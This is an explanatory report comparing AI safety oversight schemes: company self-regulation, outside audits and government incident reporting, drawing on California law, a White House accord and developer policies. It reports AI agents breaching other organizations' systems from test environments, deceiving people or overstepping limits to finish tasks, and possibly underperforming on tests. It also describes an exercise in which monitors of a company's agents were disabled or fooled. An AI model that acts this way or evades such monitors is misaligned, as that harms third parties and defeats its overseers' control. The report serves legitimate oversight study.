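# Who checks AI safety and who is told: self-regulation, independent verification and government incident-sharing compared

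## Three ways to oversee AI safety and the questions that separate them

AI safety oversight means checking whether an AI company's claims about the dangers of its models are true, and acting when they are false. Three forms of it were being developed in the autumn of 2026. Under self-regulation, a company checks itself. Under independent verification, an outside body checks the company. Under government incident-sharing, companies tell a public authority when something has gone wrong, and one government may then warn another. Most real schemes combine elements of more than one form, so a scheme's name is a poor guide to what people outside the company get from it.

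The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for a profession of AI auditors, counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. It uses performance rather than computing power because what a model can do bears more directly on the harm it might cause.

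Legislators have preferred to use numerical thresholds to decide which developers a law covers. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Stricter duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

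A compute threshold is practical because a company can work out before training starts whether the law will apply to it. But the threshold can become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must reconsider the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer could verify that a model exceeds the threshold. This is difficult because the figure for the computing power used comes from the company itself. Brundage and colleagues use this figure as their example of something a verifier might confirm.

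### What there is to check

A checker can examine a model's capabilities, its safeguards, the company's conduct, or an incident after the fact. Each needs a different kind of access.

Capabilities are what a model can do when a competent person asks, such as finding a hole in a bank's software or talking a novice through making a nerve agent. Testers assess them by setting tasks, so the results are only as good as the tasks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They also raise the possibility that models strategically underperform, in which case a low score would be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

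Safeguards are measures meant to prevent those capabilities from causing harm. They include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, and protecting its weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft. Testing a safeguard mostly means trying to defeat it. There is some evidence that such testing helps. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

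A company's conduct is harder to see from outside than its model's behavior. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it judges and contains catastrophic risk. Prompting the model can't show whether the company ran the tests it committed to in its framework or skipped them to meet a launch date. To find out, an outsider needs governance records and interviews with staff. This access matters because safety teams can come under internal pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early.

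Investigating an incident means finding out which model did what, to whose systems, and whether it has stopped. Much of the evidence may be in logs that the company holds, and somebody has to know that there was an incident before anybody can examine them.

The outsiders who do this work go by two names. An evaluator tests models or investigates incidents, and needs no licence to do so. An auditor checks a company's controls against a stated standard or law. (The word "verification" also has a narrow sense, in which it means confirming one specific claim. "Independent verification" as the name of an arrangement is broader, and takes in both evaluators and auditors.)

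### The three arrangements as pure types

Under pure self-regulation, the company runs the checks, decides what to disclose, and reports mainly to its own management and board. The argument for it is that the people who trained a model can examine anything they like and know where to look. Brundage and colleagues, who want something stronger, raise two objections. Developers may fail to foresee the harm their systems could do, partly because close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts. They also have a conflict of interest, since the firm racing for market position decides whether its own product is too risky to release. More honesty would resolve the conflict of interest, but developers could still fail to foresee harm.

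Independent verification means that a body outside the company examines its models, safeguards or conduct and reaches its own conclusions. If an outside firm reruns the company's chosen tests and confirms the scores, it has verified those results, but the company decided what was tested. Outsiders also tend to lack access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that do grant access typically use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

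Government incident-sharing combines incident reporting, in which companies tell a public authority, with notification between governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The argument for incident-sharing is that a government cannot respond to a danger it has not heard about, and California's legislators gave roughly this reason for making reports compulsory.

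Self-regulation and independent verification differ in who checks safety. Government incident-sharing concerns who is told about incidents, and an authority that receives a report may never have examined the model involved. The three therefore don't form a single scale from lax to strict, and a company can be subject to all three at once.

### Who verifies, who decides on disclosure, who receives the report

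A comparison therefore has to ask separately who verifies the claim, who decides what others may learn of the result, and who receives the report.

Safety findings can go to six kinds of recipient: a company's management, its board, an evaluator, a public authority, another government, and the public, which includes customers, insurers, journalists and researchers at other firms. Management can stop a release the same day, the board can overrule management, and an evaluator may need the company's internal findings to do its work. These recipients seldom get the same document. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to executives, the board and in some cases regulators, and give everyone else a summary or redacted version. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so citizens have no right under that law to read the reports a state office holds.

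An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A developer called Larch hires an outside laboratory to find out whether its new model's safeguards stop people from using it to write a computer worm. The laboratory is competent and nobody pressures it. After three weeks it has beaten the safeguards in 6 out of 40 attempts, and it writes up the result. Its contract lets Larch decide what to publish. Larch fixes the weakness, releases the model and publishes a short, accurate statement that an independent laboratory tested the safeguards and Larch strengthened them in response. The worm never left the laboratory, no law where Larch operates requires it to report a failed test, and Larch tells no authority.

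An outsider did the verification, but Larch controlled publication, and only its management received the full report. Someone who reads the paragraph would probably classify Larch as an example of independent verification, without knowing about the 6 in 40 result or whether anyone repeated the test after the patch.

Changing one answer changes who is left uninformed. If the laboratory may publish, the public and the authority both learn the number from the news. If the law requires Larch to report failed tests, the authority learns of them, but the public may not.

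The opposite combination, in which developers report to government but no outsider checks the reports, already exists in California's SB 53. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that requirement among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition, along with an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The bill kept the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is the legal term in the California, New York and Illinois laws for events that a frontier developer must report.

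### Trust and enforcement

Besides who checks and who is told, the value of an oversight scheme depends on trust and enforcement. Trust is the reason an outsider has to believe a safety claim, and enforcement is what happens if the claim is false or the check fails. A scheme can be strong on one and weak on the other.

If Larch's laboratory could publish, outsiders would have good reason to believe its number, but Larch could still go on selling the model. Other schemes have penalties but little outside checking. Under SB 53, a frontier developer faces civil penalties for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. But the penalty deters false statements only if companies expect someone to notice them. If a company expects to get caught in one false statement out of a hundred, a $10 million fine deters it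 about as much as a certain charge of $100,000. (These numbers are made up and ignore reputation.) Outside checks are meant to raise the chance of detection, and doubling that chance deters as much as doubling the fine.

Audits also differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for them. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They put the best practice of January 2026 at level one, so by their account even a good outside check at that time rested partly on the company's word. They consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

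Enforcement does not have to come from a state, either. The same proposal expects investors, insurers and corporate customers to favour developers that pass rigorous audits, so a bad result would cost a developer money even without a regulator. This seems plausible for products on sale, provided those customers learn the result, but it would put less pressure on a developer that uses a model only in-house.

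### September 2026

All three arrangements advanced within three weeks. On 9 September California's governor signed SB 813, under which the state will designate qualified AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one. On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would open a channel for AI incidents, and Chinese state media confirmed it the next day, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026), which draws on AFP. The American fact sheet uses the term "SI incidents" because President Trump wants "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The same preference explains the name of the White House Accord on Super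 Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary commitment that Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September.

The Accord resembles self-regulation but includes an outside check. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as three instructions, the last being "police yourselves". The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). One of its four layers of controls is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares that clause to California's new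 process for validating auditors. The comparison is limited because the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

The Accord is partly independent verification, because it uses an outside auditor. But its reporting is self-regulation, since the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board and none of the four commitments mentions publication or a public authority. Under SB 53, the company writes its own framework and the state receives the incident reports. Because both schemes mix approaches, it makes more sense to classify their parts separately than to put each scheme in a single category.

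Comparing the three arrangements on each of the three questions gives a table with nine cells. The useful entries come from actual laws, contracts and incidents, because the definitions only describe how each arrangement would ideally work.

| | Who verifies? | Who decides what to disclose? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-regulation** | | | |
| **Independent verification** | | | |
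| **Government incident-sharing** | | | |

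## How companies check themselves and choose what to reveal

A company that regulates itself usually starts from a safety framework, a document listing the model capabilities the company would consider dangerous and the precautions it will take when a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

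### From a threshold to a system card

The company first decides what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to invent a new weapon of this kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, which for now mostly means systems working inside AI companies. The fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

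The fourth threshold takes a lot of judgment to apply. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. If better chips and algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled pace would produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes a steady pace of progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That change is defensible because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it was made by the company whose models the threshold applies to, with the approval of its own board.

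Next, staff test the model. Anthropic has warned that scores can change with details such as whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Anthropic (2026) has also published a list of its lapses in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. Anthropic considered the added risk small, but outsiders can't easily check that because they learned of the lapses from Anthropic.

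The company then has to judge the results. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It now publishes such judgments in a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the case could fail, for instance if models recognize tests more often than the company thinks. One section contains Claude's own review of the assessment, which may be an easy way to find objections but is hardly independent, since Claude is the model family being assessed.

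A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the company tested it and what it found. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so a release doesn't have to wait for one, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The company may cut material from the public version of a Risk Report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or because publication would be dangerous. Since a revision in July, it has had to disclose that each cut exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. The revision also narrowed access inside the company. The complete text used to go to all staff with regular clearance, and now it must go to at least 200 employees.

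Anthropic also grades its own progress on safety work. One goal was to build an internal method for defeating its chemical and biological weapons filters that would find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses in the filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. This may be a real achievement, but Anthropic chose the goal and the deadline, ran the comparison, and judged the result itself.

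### Who inside the company can overrule whom

At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors, hear about the decision afterwards.

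As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the report if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its model adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. This extra approval is sensible because every company in a race can argue that others are doing it anyway.

The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. Otherwise, the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is past the threshold. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

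Employees are also a check. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Because 200 people read the unredacted text, it would be hard to hide that a public version was misleading, although an employee who spoke up could still face serious consequences.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company planned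 to revise its rules, so these details may change. In both companies, safety staff advise, but the decision is made by an executive who also answers to investors for a late product.

### The Accord, layer by layer

The White House Accord calls for a similar chain of checks from its six signatories. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. In the first layer, controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. The named concerns are cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that any problems get fixed.

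In the third layer, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". However, the company decides what they are intended to do. If it designs a filter to stop nine out of ten requests for help with a nerve agent, and the filter does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended even though one request in ten gets through. The wording allows an auditor to ask whether nine out of ten is good enough, but companies are not obliged to hire one who will.

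The fourth layer is an independent board committee. It oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find. The text gives the committee no explicit power to stop a release.

A signatory can comply without sharing any report, including its auditor's findings, beyond its board. Yet according to the text, the four layers will give the public "confidence". Signatories can choose to disclose more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the Accord when announcing that the evaluator METR has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments.

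The signatories added that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not specify how it would work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin calls the safeguards sensible but expects that the pledge won't slow anyone down until they lose more from safety failures than they gain from racing ahead.

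### How long disclosure took in 2026

Recently disclosed incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Mascellino reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. He does not mention Google, but that doesn't show that Google had no incidents.

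The dates below come from four sources. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) shows that OpenAI was publicly discussing its agents' role by 6 August. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the first three Anthropic cases, and Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) mentions the fourth. A dash marks a date these sources don't give.

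| Incident | Event | Company knew | Company disclosed | Who spoke first | Delay from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 6 August | Hugging Face, on 16 July | At most 24 days from the end of the attack |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | — | 30 July | Anthropic | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Meta: testing incident | — | — | By 6 August | — | — |
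| Anthropic: fourth case | — | — | By 9 September | Anthropic | — |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare | — | — | By 30 September | — | — |

The Hugging Face row combines two delays. OpenAI took seven days after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, then at most 17 more days to speak publicly about their part. The victim had made the attack public four days before OpenAI reached that conclusion, ahead of both the company and the press. A stricter duty of candour would not have shortened the first week, because OpenAI had no finding to disclose yet, but better monitoring might have.

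The missing discovery date matters a great deal for the first three Anthropic cases because slow detection and slow disclosure call for different remedies. If the company discovered the April intrusion in late July, it disclosed it quickly but took about three months to notice it. If it knew in May, it noticed the intrusion quickly but waited weeks to disclose it. Either would fit the 91 to 120 days between the intrusion and its disclosure.

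An average of these delays would make companies seem quicker to disclose incidents than they are, because a table compiled in early autumn includes quick disclosures but misses slow ones. For example, an intrusion on 1 August that took 120 days to disclose would not become public until 29 November. The table also omits incidents that companies never noticed or chose to conceal, so the delays can't be used to estimate how often companies stay silent.

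A company that speaks first also gets to describe what happened. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the intrusions were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Misconfigured tests and misaligned goals need very different fixes, and readers without the logs had little basis for deciding which explanation was right.

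### What companies tell one another

Companies can warn competitors without telling anyone else. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company finds a way past its weapons filter, the others can test their own filters against it before an attacker does. Companies may be willing to share such details with one another because the details won't become public.

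The agreement covers only members. It excludes governments, outside evaluators, smaller developers and companies like Hugging Face, which don't train frontier models but might be attacked by a member's model. The Forum's membership also differs from the Accord's. Four of the Accord's six signatories belonged to the Forum in 2025, but xAI and Nvidia did not. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the industry may end up with two overlapping groups with different commitments.

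### The nuclear precedent

People who think an industry can police itself often point to American nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a minor cooling malfunction. Investigators blamed inadequate emergency training and poorly designed instruments and alarms. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. One operator's failure had hurt them all, and by December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors include experts from competing companies.

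David Victor, a professor of public policy, argues in the Los Angeles Times for an AI body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows how it works but is not neutral. He credits it with nearly five decades of safer reactors and better economic performance. In his account, it succeeded because the industry supplied the best experts, and review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than nothing. He also separates two jobs that regulators tend to combine. INPO learns about new dangers and spreads the lessons, but leaves it to others to set binding rules and punish those who break them.

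Speed is another advantage of self-regulation. The institute existed within nine months of the accident, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Legislatures don't work at that pace, and because AI tests go out of date in weeks, slow rulemaking may produce bad rules.

A company knows its model better than anyone else does, but it may know less about who might misuse it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says the federal government has capabilities that no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

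The analogy with nuclear power is also weaker than it looks. INPO sends people from other companies to inspect each plant, which in this report's terms is industry-run independent verification, whereas companies under the Accord don't inspect each other. AI companies would also find such inspections harder to accept. Most American utilities in 1979 held regional monopolies, so an engineer who learned another utility's procedures couldn't use them to take its customers. Victor expects few AI companies to lend key staff to an inspection body or let their intellectual property leak, and he proposes hiring engineers directly. Bhardwaj adds that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that reactors are harder to hide than model weights.

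American reactors also answer to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses them and can order them to close. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO cannot close a plant, and it does not publish its evaluations of individual plants. It can embarrass a plant's managers in front of their peers, and managers who ignore it still have to worry about the commission.

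Bhardwaj holds that private coordination works only within a wider system of verification and public authority, and that without one it can turn into a cartel or a public-relations exercise. Victor observes that industries regulate themselves more from fear of disaster and harsher government rules than from altruism. He suspects that AI's biggest problem may be that the US government can no longer credibly threaten such rules. That threat made the nuclear arrangement work, and an administration that tells companies to police themselves is not making it. Victor also doesn't think any escape by an AI agent so far has been serious enough to frighten AI companies the way Three Mile Island frightened the utilities.

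### Competition and the pledge to pause

Competition can weaken the caution that a shared reputation encourages among companies, as Anthropic's policy shows. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In practice, the commitment was never absolute. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

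Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the unilateral pledge. It took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic (2026) announced it. In the current text, Anthropic still argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

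The argument has force, but how much depends on the length of the pause. Taking three weeks to fix a filter would hardly end a company's influence on the field, while pausing for a year might. Every developer can also make the same argument equally well. If each will stop only when the others do, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic comes close to saying this itself, since its policy names third-party governance of all relevant developers as the best way to put its safety recommendations into effect.

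Anthropic's remaining promises are conditional. If it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match their standard and delay if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but doesn't promise to delay.

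None of these promises commits Anthropic to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in such cases. It is also hard for outsiders to hold the company to its promises, because these depend on what it believes about other companies' unreleased models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

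A defender could say that the new promises are at least believable. A company under enough pressure might have broken the old pledge, and outsiders learn more from a promise that will be kept, even if it is modest. But some people had relied on the old pledge. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. He had no way to do so when Anthropic withdrew the pledge, because no contract or law made it enforceable and the company was free to drop it before it became hard to keep.

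Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks that a company's example can lead competitors to behave more responsibly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. This is his own account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible, especially for practices that are easy to copy. Anthropic has also made sacrifices for caution at times. Amodei's reply to Calvin's complaints cites its aggressive filtering of biology requests and its delay of a model called Mythos. A long pause would be a far greater sacrifice than either, and Amodei does not rely on example alone to bring one about. His essay also proposes legislation with compulsory audits and speed limits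 on AI systems that improve themselves.

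## How outside verifiers are chosen, paid and given access

If audits become compulsory, as Amodei proposes, their value will depend on what counts as an audit. It could mean two weeks of sending prompts to a model or several years of sitting in on the company's decisions. It also matters who picks and pays the auditor, because an auditor hoping the company will hire it again has a reason to be lenient.

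### What an auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues base their four AI Assurance Levels largely on how much an auditor can see for itself. At level 1, the auditor has black-box access. It sends prompts to the model and reads the replies as a customer would, but it can also switch off the safety filters and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Level 2 gives intermediate ("gray-box") access and includes the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Level 3 gives white-box access, which adds the weights and whatever happens inside the model.

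| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
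| 2: moderate | Months, at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety cases; past incidents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
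| 4: very high | Continuous | Level 3 access plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Suppose Larch, the invented developer whose safeguards failed in 6 of 40 attempts, secretly trains a second model with no safeguards and uses it only in-house. A level 1 auditor would almost certainly miss this model, because level 1 auditors largely trust the company's statements. A level 2 auditor might notice inconsistencies in the computing records, but it works from samples and assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. A level 3 auditor compares the work done by the company's chips with the training runs the company has declared, which should expose a large secret run. Catching a small one requires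 level 4, where the hardware produces records that are hard to forge, auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering, and people can earn bounties for reporting undeclared computing. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China may one day require level 4.

A typical level 1 conclusion would be that the auditor spent three weeks on a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion applies only to that system, and only until the developer changes it, but a customer who hears only that the company passed an audit may think it applies to the whole company.

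Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. The revenue threshold for California's stricter duties is $500 million a year, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. Fear of leaks and a shortage of skilled auditors therefore look like bigger obstacles to deeper audits than cost. In January 2026 the group expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of them work for bodies that would carry out the audits, so they have an interest in demand for thorough ones, though they also know better than most what access they have lacked.

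When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may read confidential files in a sealed-off environment, and its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to work in a similar way, on monitored devices or on the developer's premises. Developers also have to be kept from watching the tests, because they could use what they see to train their next model to pass them. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

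Evaluators often don't get the time that even level 1 assumes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the GPT-6 Astra model before its public release. It narrowed its assessment and ended up with four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that turns down a four-day test doesn't get to test the model, and the company can release it anyway.

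The tests themselves have limits that more time would not fix. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to get results that apply beyond the setting tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they act when they think nobody is watching. Deeper access helps a little with this, because a level 2 auditor can look inside the model for signs that it is holding back, while a level 1 auditor has only its answers and written reasoning.

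### METR's assessment of four companies

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California, assess the AI agents they were using internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI and how fast that AI was improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, covers 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked each which confidential facts METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

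METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It made sense to assess the company, because agents inside a company can cause trouble long before anyone releases a model.

METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge AI agents' capabilities. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions.

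METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. These findings are compatible, because cheating to complete a task serves a much narrower goal than cheating to survive.

To test whether a misbehaving model would have the opportunity to act undetected, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a human can plan privately, while the most advanced models still reasoned through hard tasks in text that a monitor can read. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the plot almost immediately if they had also read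 the researcher's notes, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same.

METR judged that agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, also from METR, now lists a second exercise covering August to October 2026.

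The pilot seems to fall between levels 1 and 2 as Brundage and colleagues define them. It had much of the breadth of level 2, since METR looked at whole companies and at incidents they had reported to it privately. But a four-week window is more typical of level 1, and METR took some important claims on trust. Its argument that monitoring was likely to work rests partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If one of them had, its models' reasoning might look clear to monitors while hiding what the models were doing. METR also had better evidence about monitoring at Anthropic, where its researcher tested the software from inside, than at the other three companies. It could not stop a company from withdrawing quietly before approving the use of its information.

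### Who appoints the auditor

The four companies joined METR's pilot voluntarily. NPR reported at the end of September 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluations. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but states have gone further.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Each developer would have picked its auditor, published a redacted report and shown the attorney general the full text on request.

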